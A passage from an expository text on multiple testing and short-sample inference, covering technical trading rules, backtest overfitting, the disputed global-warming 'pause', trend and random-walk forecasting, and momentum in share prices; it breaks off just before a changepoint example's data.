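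A larger search can strengthen the evidence as well as weaken it. For 1915–1938, the corrected p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.097 as the test expanded to the first 500 rules, because none of them beat the best rule found early in the search. It fell below 0.002 when the test added a rule that earned 20 percent a year. The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest nominal p-value by the number of rules. It protects against false positives but is often much too strict, because it doesn't account for how much the rules overlap.

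The Reality Check also cannot correct for rules that the analyst leaves out. If traders had tried and dropped many other kinds of rule, the corrected p-values would still be too low.

The table's results for 1987–1996 come from the rules that performed best in those same ten years, so they are not a true out-of-sample test, which uses data that played no part in choosing the rule. Sullivan and colleagues also ran such a test on the five-day rule, the best up to the end of 1986. The rule earned 2.8 percent a year over the next ten years, with a p-value of 0.322.

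The results for the decade were much the same without 1987, so the stock market crash that October doesn't seem to explain them. Another possible explanation is that the rules really worked until faster computers and cheaper trading let people exploit the pattern, which removed it.

### Choosing in advance and paying to trade

On paper, a trader before 1987 could have done nearly as well as the best rule without knowing in advance which rule that would be. Sullivan and colleagues simulated a trader who each day followed whichever of the 7,846 rules had made the most money so far. Over the century, this trader earned 14.9 percent a year, compared with 17.2 percent for the rule that turned out to be best.

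The larger difficulty was carrying out the trades. The simulated trader made about 62 trades a year, so costs of 0.24 percent per trade would have wiped out the profit. The simulation also assumed that the trader could trade at the same closing price that gave the signal. If some of the shares in an index have not traded since the morning, the index's closing value leaves out the afternoon's news and catches up the next day. The index then appears to continue its move, but nobody can buy at the old price. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed every trade by a day, the simulated profit fell to 4.6 percent a year, still before costs.

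Bajgrowicz and Scaillet (2012), in *Technical trading revisited*, examined the same 7,846 rules with data up to 2011. They looked for a group of good rules because investors rarely rely on just one. They set the false discovery rate, the expected share of merely lucky rules in the group, at 10 percent. Each month they chose a group using the previous month's prices and followed it for the next month. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.

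| Period | Sharpe ratio when chosen | Sharpe ratio the next month |
|---|---|---|
| 1897–1914 | 3.41 | 0.47 |
| 1915–1938 | 4.62 | 0.01 |
| 1939–1962 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| 1962–1986 | 5.34 | −0.31 |
| 1987–1996 | 4.52 | −0.34 |
| 1997–2011 | 4.55 | −0.74 |

These figures leave out trading costs. A cost of 0.30 to 0.35 percent per transaction would have wiped out the profit in the first period, and less than 0.05 percent would have been enough in the next two. Bajgrowicz and Scaillet consider anything below 0.5 percent a low assumption from the early 1990s on, and say that costs were much higher before the United States deregulated brokers' commissions in 1975. Even most of the rules that turned out to be good were not profitable after costs. For 1939–1962, a cost of 0.7 percent was enough to leave no rule with a detectable profit, and after 1962 the study found none even without costs.

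The monthly test is less conclusive than it seems, because a month has only about 21 trading days, far too few to separate good rules from lucky ones among thousands. The choices would have been poor even if some rules had lasting value. Choosing every six months gave similar results, but six months is still short. The failure of the five-day rule after 1986 is better evidence against a lasting advantage, because that rule had succeeded for the previous ninety years. The case against the rules based on trading costs is strong throughout.

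Bajgrowicz and Scaillet limit their conclusion to common rules applied to daily prices of large American companies. They think the growth of high-frequency trading suggests that other automated strategies do make money.

### Overfitting a backtest

A backtest simulates a trading rule on past prices, and a computer can run thousands in an afternoon. In 2014 David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Marcos López de Prado and Qiji Jim Zhu worked out how quickly testing many rules leads to overfitting, which means fitting a rule to the noise in the data. Over y years, the measured yearly Sharpe ratio of a useless rule has a standard deviation of about 1/√y, or 0.45 for five years of data. The best of 45 independent useless rules tested on those five years should score about 2.2 standard deviations above zero, which is a Sharpe ratio of about 1. Many investors would consider that good, even though the rule's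 expected future Sharpe ratio is zero.

Setting aside some data for a final test helps only if the analyst uses them only once. If the rule fails and the analyst adjusts it and tries again, the reserved data become part of the search. After 20 independent attempts with useless rules, the chance that at least one passes at the 5 percent level is 64 percent.

Published research has a similar problem. In 2007, Cheol-Ho Park and Scott Irwin reviewed 95 modern studies of technical trading and found that 56 reported positive results, 20 negative and 19 mixed. But they warned that many of the studies had problems with data snooping, rules chosen in hindsight, or estimates of risk and costs. Journals may also be more willing to publish profitable rules than unprofitable ones.

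Some of what people find by searching is more than luck. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 published predictors of share returns, most of them based on company accounts or other information besides past prices. In 2016 they reported that profits were lower than in the original data by 26 percent in the period before publication and by 58 percent after it. Data snooping can account for at most about the first 26 percent, since that fall came before publication. McLean and Pontiff attributed the further fall to investors who read the research and traded on it.

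### A pause in search of its dates

People can also choose which part of the global temperature record to look at. A very strong El Niño made 1998 exceptionally hot. A line drawn from that year to 2008 or 2012 in HadCRUT3, the British record of the time, was almost flat. Many people concluded that global warming had stopped, and climate scientists began to write about a "pause" or "hiatus".

Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018), in *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context*, found 224 scientific articles up to 2016 that referred to a "pause" or "hiatus" in global warming in the title or abstract. Only 90 specified both the dates of the pause and the temperature data used. The start years ranged from 1995 to 2004 and the lengths from about 10 to 20 years, and few articles gave any statistical reason for their start year. In most of the early articles, the term meant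 that warming had stopped, while in later ones it often meant only that warming had slowed.

A hot first year has a large effect on a short trend. If an El Niño makes the first of 15 years 0.15 °C warmer, the fitted slope falls by about 0.04 °C per decade, a fifth of the long-term warming rate. If an analyst also ends the previous period in 1998, the same hot year makes that period's trend a little steeper, which further widens the difference between the two trends.

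### How unusual was 2001–2014?

Other authors dated the slowdown from 2001, which avoids the El Niño of 1998. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, tested this version with HadCRUT4, the successor to HadCRUT3, and with NASA's record, GISTEMP.

In HadCRUT4, the temperature rose by 0.172 °C per decade from 1972 to 2000 and by only 0.030 °C per decade from 2001 to 2014. Yearly values differed from the earlier trend line by about 0.103 °C. If the noise is independent from year to year, the slope of a line through 14 such values has a standard error of about 0.068 °C per decade. The later trend is lower by 0.142 °C per decade, or about 2.1 standard errors. A 14-year period chosen at random has just under a 2 percent chance of a shortfall at least that large.

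But people had noticed these 14 years because the warming was slow, so Rahmstorf and colleagues estimated how often such a slow period would turn up somewhere in the record if the trend had not changed. They generated 10,000 artificial temperature series, each 43 years long to match 1972–2014. Every series had the same steady trend, 0.172 °C per decade for HadCRUT4, with random yearly noise of the observed size. They then counted the series in which at least one 14-year period warmed as slowly as 2001–2014 had. They did the same for GISTEMP with its own trend and noise.

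| Record | Trend 1972–2000, °C per decade | Trend 2001–2014, °C per decade | Chance in one random period | Chance somewhere in 43 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 | 0.172 | 0.030 | under 2% | 31% |
| GISTEMP | 0.173 | 0.074 | under 10% | 73% |

Rahmstorf and colleagues compare this with rolling two dice. Two ones on the first roll are some evidence that the dice are loaded, since the chance with fair dice is 1 in 36. But someone who rolls fair dice 30 times has a 57 percent chance of seeing two ones at least once. A 43-year record contains 30 different 14-year periods, but they overlap so much that they offer fewer than 30 independent chances. The increase from 2 to 31 percent is about what 20 independent tests would produce.

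In 96 percent of the artificial series, some stretch warmed as slowly as GISTEMP did from 2000 to 2012, so such a stretch was to be expected.

These percentages are, if anything, too low. Positively correlated noise would have produced slow periods more often. Rahmstorf and colleagues also searched only for periods of exactly 14 years, although the people who noticed the slowdown could just as easily have chosen 12 or 16.

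The correction would be unnecessary if someone had chosen the dates for a reason unrelated to the temperatures. If oceanographers had announced in 2000 that a change in the Pacific would slow the warming from 2001 to 2014, 2 percent would be the right figure for HadCRUT4. Start years vary widely in the literature, which makes it hard to argue that the dates came from such a prediction.

A test that allows for the search also has little power to detect a real change. The trend in 2001–2014 would have had to be about zero or slightly negative for less than 5 percent of the artificial HadCRUT4 series to contain a period of warming as slow as the real one. Warming could have slowed to half its earlier rate without the test detecting it. Rahmstorf and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the trend may have occurred. Their result shows that the temperature record gives no good reason to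 believe the rate changed, but it does not show that the rate stayed the same.

### Two lines with a gap between them

Many analysts fitted one line to temperatures up to the start of the supposed pause and another to temperatures after that point, without requiring the lines to meet. In HadCRUT4, the second line begins above the end of the first, so together they imply that the planet suddenly became warmer around 2001 and then warmed slowly. People who talked about the slowdown rarely mentioned the jump.

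The gap also affects the statistics. A single straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, while two separate lines have four. An analyst who compares only the slopes overlooks the change in height, which also helps the lines fit the noise. The Chow test accounts for both changes by checking whether two lines reduce the errors by more than two extra adjustable numbers usually would by chance. For a break in 2001, the p-value was 0.0635 in HadCRUT4 and 0.295 in the record of the US agency NOAA. Neither is significant at the 5 percent level, even before correcting for the choice of 2001.

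Most of the apparent slowdown disappears if the trend lines before and after 2001 have to meet in that year. Rahmstorf and colleagues tested this with five temperature records and found no change of slope that was significant even at the 20 percent level. Risbey and colleagues did the same for trends beginning in 1998. The HadCRUT3 trend was near zero for end years from 2008 to 2012 when a gap was allowed between the lines, but when the lines had to meet, the trend never fell below 0.1 °C per decade in any record.

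A gap can be legitimate, for example when a change of thermometer shifts a record overnight. An analyst who knows about the change should allow for a jump. A jump in the Earth's underlying temperature needs a physical explanation, because warming the upper ocean takes a great deal of heat.

### The case for a real slowdown

Fyfe, Meehl and other leading climate scientists disagreed with this dismissal in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (2016), rejecting claims that the slowdown lacked a sound scientific basis or support from observations. A post of the same title on the blog Climate Lab Book describes the commentary as mainly a reply to two papers. Thomas Karl and colleagues had concluded from corrected data that there was no slowdown, and Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues had found nothing particularly unusual about the period.

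Fyfe and colleagues argued that the comparison should start in 1972, because including earlier decades of little warming lowers the baseline rate and hides a later slowdown. They found that warming was significantly slower from 2001 to 2014 than from 1972 to 2000. Rahmstorf and colleagues used the same baseline and reached the opposite conclusion, so the disagreement is about whether to allow for the choice of 2001–2014, not about the starting date. They also complained that the commentary by Fyfe and colleagues included no statistical analysis to support its claim.

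Neither side thought the slowdown cast doubt on global warming. Fyfe preferred the word "slowdown" to "hiatus" and stressed that the slowdown did not undermine the theory, according to a Nature report quoted in HotWhopper's *Global surface warming continues* (2016).

The better argument for studying the slowdown is that a fluctuation can have a cause worth knowing even if it isn't statistically significant. In 2013 Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie ran a climate model with surface temperatures in the eastern tropical Pacific set to match observations. The model reproduced the slow warming of the preceding years, which suggests that a cool Pacific had temporarily offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases. It also reproduced the faster warming before that. This matters because a researcher explaining one selected period can try winds, volcanoes, the sun and pollution until something fits.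 An explanation that also works for other periods is less likely to be a product of that search.

Rahmstorf and colleagues call the search for physical causes a fruitful topic, but one separate from the question of whether the trend had changed.

### The pause as it looked at the time

Risbey and colleagues repeated the tests with the versions of the temperature records available in each year, to check whether the data looked different enough at the time to justify what scientists wrote about a pause.

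The older versions did show less warming. Buoys had gradually replaced ships as a source of sea-surface temperatures. Buoys give slightly cooler readings, so the change made the ocean seem to warm more slowly. HadCRUT also had few measurements from the Arctic, which was warming two to three times as fast as the rest of the world. When HadCRUT4 replaced HadCRUT3 in 2012, the trend since 1998 rose by about 0.05 °C per decade.

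Risbey and colleagues then made artificial series in the same way as Rahmstorf and colleagues, but tried many start years and lengths. With GISTEMP, none of the supposed pauses was unusual, whichever version they used. The most favorable case for a pause was HadCRUT as it stood at the time, with a gap allowed between the lines. A few periods of 13, 14 or 16 years warmed so slowly that only 4 to 5 percent of the artificial series contained a slower one. Given how many periods they tried, these few results are weak evidence. When they required the lines to meet, the figure was always at least 10 percent.

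They also tested the stronger claim that warming had stopped. With separate lines, ruling out a zero trend during the supposed pause took about 17 years of data, no longer than during an earlier slow spell. With connected lines, it took about 12 years.

From this they concluded that biased data and incomplete statistics had together created the impression of a pause. A 2017 review by Iselin Medhaug and colleagues had been more conciliatory, saying that whether there was a pause depended on the period, the data and the hypothesis. Risbey and colleagues replied that these choices were not equally good, since some data had known biases and some tests were incomplete.

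They also argued that scientists who adopted the word "pause" had confused the public and may have delayed action on climate change. Richard Betts of the Met Office objected in a statement published by the Science Media Centre (2018). He found the analysis useful but said that scientists should be free to investigate an interesting phenomenon, even if the results complicated matters for the public. His objection is a reasonable defense of research into the causes, but it doesn't address the criticism that many papers presented the pause as an established fact without testing whether it was unusual.

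The attention was also one-sided. Lewandowsky and colleagues compared all the 15-year trends between 1970 and 2014 and found that the one furthest from the average was the unusually fast warming of 1992–2006, which never got a name of its own. When 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new heat record in most data sets, people began to talk about acceleration instead. Rahmstorf and colleagues tested this claim by the same standard and found that those three years were also consistent with the steady trend since the 1970s.

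## Inferring the long run from a short run

Even a period that nobody cherry-picked may be too short to reveal much about the long run. The number of years needed depends on how large the noise is and, even more, on whether shocks fade or permanently change the level.

### How long a trend takes to show

Suppose a trend-stationary series has independent yearly noise with a standard deviation of σ. The variance of a least-squares slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the dates from the middle of the period. For n consecutive years that sum is n(n² − 1)/12, so the standard error of the slope is

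σ√(12/(n(n² − 1)))

Doubling the length of the record cuts the error in the estimated slope by a factor of about 2.8, because each extra year adds an observation at one end of the period, where observations have the most leverage on the slope.

For global temperature, σ is about 0.10 °C and the trend is about 0.17 °C per decade. The table shows how often a fitted line would slope downward even though the true trend never changes.

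| Years of data | Standard error, °C per decade | Chance of a downward slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6% |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 0.02 | practically none |

Ten years of data are consistent with anything from slight cooling to more than twice the true rate of warming. It takes 12 years of data for the trend to be two standard errors from zero, or about 17 if the noise has an autocorrelation of 0.6.

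The drift of a random walk takes much longer to estimate. The estimate is the average step, and its standard error is σ/√n for n steps with standard deviation σ, so halving the error takes a record four times as long. If a stock market returns an average of 6 percentage points a year more than a savings account, with a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 18 percent, it takes 36 years for the drift to be two standard errors from zero (2 × 18/√n = 6). After ten years the standard error is still 5.7 percentage points, and there is a 15 percent chance that savers have done better than shareholders.

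These invented figures are close to real ones. *Momentum Crashes* (Daniel and Moskowitz, 2014) reports an average excess return of 7.7 percent a year for the US market from 1927 to early 2013, with a volatility of 18.8 percent. At those values, it takes about 24 years for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Even over the full 86 years, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so the true average could be 4 percent or 11 percent.

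More frequent readings greatly improve estimates of a random walk's volatility but not of its drift, since the average step depends only on the first and last values. A year of daily prices is enough to estimate volatility to within about 10 percent.

Monthly temperatures add little to yearly ones because neighboring months are so alike, and they can make a chart misleading. Benestad (2012), in *Data presentation*, criticized a graph that two professors and a statistician had used to argue that global warming had stopped. It showed only the last 17 years, month by month, on a stretched time axis. Benestad plotted the yearly means of the same data and found a warming rate similar to the one in the longer record. The monthly version had 12 times as many points, but the extra points added mostly short-term noise.

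### Forecasting further ahead than the record goes back

A forecaster who extends a random walk makes two errors. One comes from the shocks still to come, whose variance adds up to τσ² over τ steps. The other comes from the drift. An average of m past steps has a variance of σ²/m, and the forecaster multiplies any mistake in it by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variance of the forecast error is

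σ²(τ + τ²/m)

At short horizons, most of the forecast error comes from the new shocks. Once the forecast horizon is longer than the record, the error in the drift contributes more. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error in multiples of σ.

| Steps ahead | Drift from 5 steps | Drift from 20 steps | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
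| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

For a trend-stationary series, the main problem is estimating the slope. When a line fitted to ten years of temperatures is extended by 30 years, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.39 °C, roughly three-quarters of the 0.51 °C of warming being forecast. With 30 years of data it is 0.14 °C, most of which comes from noise in the final year of the forecast. Both figures depend on the trend staying the same.

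### A test on technology costs

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a formula of this kind on the costs of technologies ranging from transistors to Japanese beer. They treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, so that a steady percentage fall in cost becomes a steady downward step. Earlier work had mostly fitted a fixed trend line to the logarithms. Farmer and Lafond argue that the random walk forecasts better, especially over short horizons, because it starts from the latest cost, which may have moved away from the trend line.

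For each past year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. They divided each error by the estimated volatility so that they could pool errors for costs that hardly change, such as milk's, with errors for costs that fall steeply, such as DNA sequencing's. Five changes give only a rough estimate of volatility, and dividing by it inflates the average squared error by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of changes. With five changes, the factor is 2.

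The errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gave. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation. If costs fall unusually fast one year, they tend to do so the next year too, so five such changes contain less information than five independent ones. A correlation of about 0.45 between neighboring changes fits the errors well, but Farmer and Lafond chose that value because it fits. The average of their direct estimates corresponds to only about 0.24. The evidence is therefore stronger for how the errors grow with the horizon than for why they are larger than predicted.

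The forecasts overlap heavily, since a forecast made in 1980 for 1990 shares most of its years with one made in 1981 for 1991. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated cost records of the same lengths, made the same forecasts from them and compared the errors with the real ones. They also found that forecasts improved as they used more history. Their main comparison stops at 16 years, but the results were similar up to 35, though only five technologies had records that long. If rates of progress changed often, old data should have made the forecasts worse.

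Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13 percent a year. This makes the method look better than it is, because a forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which technologies to drop.

They then forecast the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10 percent a year over 33 years and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. The central forecast for 2030 works out at about 15 cents, and they gave about a 5 percent chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013. Without the allowance for autocorrelation, that chance would be just over 1 percent.

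*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares cost forecasts based on cumulative production with those based on time and finds that in the vast majority of cases their errors have the same sign and a similar size.

### In share prices, the sign changes with the horizon

The random walk formula assumes that future steps have the same average whatever the last few were. This is not quite true for individual shares, and the departure depends on how far back one looks.

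Share prices tend to reverse over a week or a month. *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers* (Jegadeesh and Titman, 1993) reports that two studies from 1990 found significant profits from buying the shares that had just done worst and selling those that had just done best. Some of that profit may come only from the way prices are recorded. Suppose dealers will buy a share at 99 and sell it at 101. If the last trade one day is a customer's purchase at 101 and the last trade the next day is a customer's sale at 99, the record shows a fall of 2 percent even if nobody's opinion of the company has changed. Because purchases and sales arrive in random order, an equally meaningless rise is likely to follow.

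Recent data also show reversal from one day to the next. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) describes a test on 21 million daily returns of US shares from 2016 to 2025, in which the momentum rule buys a share after a day when it rose and sells it otherwise. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) reports negative correlations between successive returns. It also reports that in 2025, following the last move earned 6.1 percent and opposing it earned 29.5 percent. But both strategies had volatility of around 140 percent, so a single year's return has a standard error of around 140 percentage points and the comparison is very weak evidence. The correlations are based on far more data, but they give small companies, whose shares reverse more, the same weight as large ones.

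Shares that have recently done better than others have tended to keep doing better over periods of three to twelve months, which economists call momentum. Jegadeesh and Titman ranked US shares by their return over the past six months, bought the top tenth, sold the bottom tenth short (a bet that they will fall) and held both positions for six months. From 1965 to 1989, the winners beat the losers by 0.95 percent a month. They tried 32 versions with different periods, and all of them made money before costs. The best version, which earned 1.49 percent a month, used twelve-month returns, a one-week wait and a three-month holding period. Even after correcting for the 32 attempts, the probability of such a strong result by chance was below 0.0006.

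They had reason to be careful about how many rules they tried. In 1967 Robert Levy reported large profits from a similar rule, but he had tried 68 rules to find it. When two other economists tested it, mostly on other years, it did no better than buying and holding.

The gain from momentum also faded. For the six-month ranking, the winners' lead over the losers reached 9.5 percent after twelve months and shrank to about 4 percent by month 36. Jegadeesh and Titman could not tell whether the shrinkage was real, since it was only 1.3 standard errors from zero. From 1941 to 1964, the lead reached about 6 percent and was almost gone after two years.

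They think investors are slow to take in news about particular companies. In the seven months after the ranking, past winners did better than past losers on the days around their earnings announcements, as if investors were still surprised by good news. In the 13 months after that, the losers did better on those days.

Over three to five years, the sign changes again. De Bondt and Thaler (1985), in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, picked the 35 shares that had done best and the 35 that had done worst over three years, then followed them for three more. On average over 16 such periods from 1933 to 1980, the losers beat the market by 19.6 percent and the winners lagged it by 5.0 percent. The difference of 24.6 percentage points was 2.2 standard errors from zero.

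De Bondt and Thaler had predicted this from people's tendency to give too much weight to recent and dramatic news. But their theory doesn't explain why the losers earned 17.7 of their 19.6 points in just the three Januaries. Many investors sell losing shares in December to reduce their taxes, which could produce a rebound in January, but hardly one that continues for years.

Critics suggested that the losers were riskier or smaller companies, which tend to have higher returns anyway. Chopra, Lakonishok and Ritter (1992), in *Measuring Abnormal Performance*, adjusted for both and still found that extreme losers beat extreme winners by 5 to 10 percent a year over five years. The effect was much stronger among small firms. The British evidence is mixed. *Return reversal in UK shares* (2006) reports that a 1995 study found a reversal of only 1.7 percent a year and attributed it to small firms,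 but argues that flaws in the study's method may have hidden a larger effect.

A chartist who says a move will continue therefore has to specify how long it has lasted and how long it will go on. A share that has tripled in three years, risen for the last six months and jumped last week gives three conflicting signals.

### Sixteen periods or five hundred

Fifty years contain only 16 separate three-year periods. An analyst can create more by starting a new one every month, but these periods overlap. In the same way, fifty years of monthly returns contain 481 overlapping pairs of a five-year return and the five-year return that follows it. If the analyst regresses the second return on the first and treats the pairs as independent, the standard error will be far too small.

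The periods overlap, like Slutzky's sums of lottery digits. Even if the monthly returns are independent, two five-year returns that start k months apart have a correlation of 1 − k/60, for the earlier returns and for the later ones alike. The variance of the estimated slope is then too small by a factor of

1 + 2Σ(1 − k/60)² ≈ 40, with the sum running from k = 1 to 59

The 481 pairs contain about as much information as 12 independent ones, slightly more than the nine pairs that periods without overlap would give. The ordinary test treats all 481 as independent, so a slope that seems to be six standard errors from zero is really about one standard error away.

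Economists have made similar criticisms of regressions that forecast long-run returns from dividends or interest rates. Both the predictors and the long-run returns change little from one month to the next. A chance relation in the monthly data therefore grows with the forecast horizon, and the same accident can look like stronger evidence at longer horizons.

De Bondt and Thaler avoided the problem in their main test by using separate periods. When they also formed portfolios every year and followed each for five years, they graphed the results but did not calculate statistical significance, because the 46 periods were not independent. Analysts can also correct the standard errors for overlap, as Jegadeesh and Titman did, or simulate the whole procedure, as Farmer and Lafond did.

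### Whether a market follows its own trend

Jegadeesh and Titman compared shares with one another. Their strategy can make money in a falling market if past winners fall less than past losers, so it doesn't test the chartist's claim that a rising price will keep rising. In *Time Series Momentum* (2012), Moskowitz, Ooi and Pedersen tested that claim on 58 futures contracts on share indexes, currencies, commodities and bonds. They found that returns persisted for one to twelve months and then partly reversed. According to a summary of the paper by AQR, an investment firm to which all three belonged, following the past year's direction was profitable for every contract. The main strategy in an early version, according to the research service CXO Advisory, was to buy each month the contracts that had returned more than Treasury bills over the past twelve months and short the others.

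Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Time-series momentum*, re-examined 55 of these markets with data from 1985 to 2015, testing in each whether the past twelve months' return predicted the next month's. The relation was significant at the 10 percent level in eight markets, compared with the five or six expected by chance, and at the 5 percent level in three, about the number expected by chance. On average, the past year's return accounted for 0.39 percent of the variation in the next month's. A useless predictor would account for about 0.28 percent in a sample of that size.

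The original evidence came from pooling all the markets in one regression, in which the slope was 4.34 standard errors from zero. Huang and colleagues object that pooling can produce such a result without any momentum. If share indexes rise over the years and natural gas falls, the indexes will usually have both a good past year and a good next month, and gas will have neither. In a pooled regression, this lasting difference between markets looks like predictability. In their simulations of data without predictability, the slope had to be at least 4.83 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 percent level, and at least 12.53 by a second method.

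They also tried a rule that ignores the recent trend and buys whatever has risen on average over its whole history. It earned about as much as following the past year's direction. The trend rule's profits were real, at least before costs, but they may have come from owning assets that tend to rise.

This is a strong objection to the claim that momentum is everywhere, though it doesn't show that momentum is absent. With 360 months of data, the test would detect a true correlation of 0.06 in a single market only about three times in ten. In their own simulations, Huang and colleagues could not reliably tell the two rules apart when they built in a modest amount of momentum. An abstract reproduced in Quantpedia's *Time-Series Momentum Works Everywhere* reports that the strategy also worked for 82 securities that earlier studies had not examined. That is better evidence against data snooping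 than against the view that the profit comes from rising assets. Two of the abstract's five authors, Ooi and Pedersen, also wrote the original study.

### Momentum crashes

Momentum among shares has a longer record. In Daniel and Moskowitz's data, the tenth of US shares with the highest past returns beat the tenth with the lowest by 17.9 percentage points a year from 1927 to 2013. But in July and August 1932 the past losers gained 232 percent and the past winners only 32 percent. From March to May 2009 the losers gained 163 percent and the winners 8 percent. Anyone who held a short position in the losers throughout either period lost more than the shares had been worth at the start.

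The timing follows from how the strategy picks shares. After a market collapse, the worst performers are mostly shares that move more than the market. Daniel and Moskowitz found that the losers could move more than three times as much as the market, while the winners moved less than half as much. If the market then rises by 10 percent, the losers gain 30 percent and the winners 5 percent, so the strategy loses 25 points. Fourteen of its 15 worst months came after the market had fallen over the previous two years, and the market rose in all 15.

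Jegadeesh and Titman found that momentum had a cumulative loss of 41 percent over three years in the period from 1927 to 1940. A researcher who looked only at the years from 1941 to 1989 would have missed this. The World Economic Forum's *What does history teach us about momentum trading?* (2015) describes research that found a similar pattern in Victorian London, where momentum had good average returns and occasional crashes. A short sample without a crash overstates the average return and understates volatility, so its standard error doesn't reveal how misleading it is.

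Daniel and Moskowitz argue that investors can partly foresee the crashes, and that betting less in volatile markets after a fall would have roughly doubled the Sharpe ratio. They acknowledge the danger of designing a remedy around so few events, and they also tested the remedy in other countries and asset classes, where it helped too.

In July 2026 momentum had its worst setback in four years, Bu Shuqing reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. This time the winners fell, as hedge funds sold technology shares at a record pace amid doubts about the returns on AI investment. A group of shares popular with small investors lost more than 25 percent from its June high. Within days, one bank's momentum index rose 11 percent in three sessions, its largest three-session gain since 2022.

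It is too early to say whether momentum has weakened. *Revisiting the Structure of Trend Premia* (2025) reports Sharpe ratios of 0.67 to 0.77 for several versions of a trend-following strategy over 2005–2025, but only 0.28 to 0.44 for 2020–2025. Over six years the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.4, so the recent figures could come from a strategy that works as well as it ever did but had bad luck, or equally from one that has stopped working.

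### Four true statements about one temperature record

In October 2012 a British newspaper article argued from the temperatures since August 1997 that global warming had stopped. In reply, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2012), in *Short term trends*, listed several facts about the HadCRUT4 record, all of them correct:

- From August 1997 to August 2012 the trend was 0.03 °C per decade.
- From August 1975 to July 1997 it was 0.16 °C per decade, and from August 1975 to August 2012 it was 0.17.
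- The last ten years were 0.15 °C warmer than the ten before, and each of the three earlier steps from one decade to the next was 0.17 °C.
- If someone had extended the 1975–1997 line to August 2012, it would have predicted an anomaly of 0.524 °C. The actual figure was 0.525.

The first fact suggests that warming had nearly stopped, and the second suggests that warming is slightly faster when the later years are included. Schmidt says that people who argue over such figures are really arguing about the future, and that few of the figures are much help in predicting it.

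The standard errors show how informative each of the four facts is about the long-term rate. A 15-year trend has an error of about 0.06 °C per decade if the noise is independent, and nearly 0.10 if it has an autocorrelation of 0.6. With the larger error, the slow trend since 1997 is about one and a half standard errors below the long-term rate. That is before any allowance for the choice of August 1997, which gave the lowest trend of any starting month before 2000. The 37-year trend has an error of only about 0.015 with independent noise, so it deserves about 15 times as much weight if the underlying rate has stayed the same. The decade averages are also steady because each comparison uses 20 years of data. The close match in August 2012, which Schmidt himself calls fortuitous, is the least informative of the four facts because a single month's weather could easily have moved the result by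 a tenth of a degree.

The website Skeptical Science made the same point with a graph it called an escalator. The graph divides the temperature record into short periods, with dates chosen so that a line drawn through each period slopes downward. The planet appears to cool in every period but ends up much warmer, because all the warming falls in the gaps between the lines.

Such a graph is easy to make. In the first table above, 30 percent of five-year periods have a downward trend by chance, and anyone choosing the dates can start each period in a hot year. Jos Hagelaars, one of Schmidt's readers, did the same with longer periods, dividing the years since 1957 into three with trends of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04 °C per decade. The newspaper's reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that the world was no warmer in 2012 than in the 1950s.

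### Why decades can be easier to forecast than months

Anyone who thinks it absurd to forecast the climate of 2050 because nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead is assuming that forecast errors keep growing with the horizon, as they do for a random walk.

Small errors in the starting state of a weather forecast grow quickly and then level off. If they double every two days, an error of 0.1 °C becomes 3.2 °C after ten days, and measuring the starting state twice as accurately extends the forecast by only two days. After a few weeks, the forecast is about as far from the truth as the weather on a random day of the same season would be, and it gets no worse. A forecaster in Chicago who has no idea whether it will rain on a given day next July can still be confident that the month will be warmer than January, because the height of the sun determines the average around which the weather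 varies.

Greenhouse gases also shift that average, but more slowly. With steady warming of 0.17 °C per decade and independent yearly noise of 0.10 °C, the chance that next year will be warmer than this one is about 55 percent. Because the warming adds up while the noise stays the same size, the chance rises to over 99.9 percent for a year three decades from now.

Climate modelers separate the response to forcing from the effect of El Niños by running a model many times from slightly different starting states. The El Niños come in different years in each run, so averaging the runs removes most of their effect. Schmidt notes that this average is often close to the long-term trend in any single run, but not to the short-term trends. He recommends thinking of the future as an underlying trend with a wide range of possible El Niños on top.

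The range is itself uncertain. Some models produce weaker swings in the tropical Pacific than the real ocean does and others produce stronger ones, and Schmidt considered it an open question whether the models covered everything El Niño might do. The forced part is also uncertain, because models differ in how strongly they respond and the cooling effect of aerosols is hard to measure. A projection for 2050 also depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit before then, which no climate model can predict.

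## Declaring that a trend has turned

Long-range forecasters usually assume that the underlying rate will stay the same, whereas chartists claim to notice when it changes. They take a moving-average crossover, a broken neckline or a fall through support as a sign that a rise has ended, and a breakout from a narrow range of prices as a sign that a new move has begun. In statistical terms, they are trying to detect in real time a changepoint (a date when the trend of a series changes). This is hard because a recent changepoint has only a few observations after it.

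### Early alarms and false alarms

Suppose that the underlying value of a share rises by 2 a week until week 16 and then falls by 2 a week. With some noise added, the prices for weeks 1 to 22 are:

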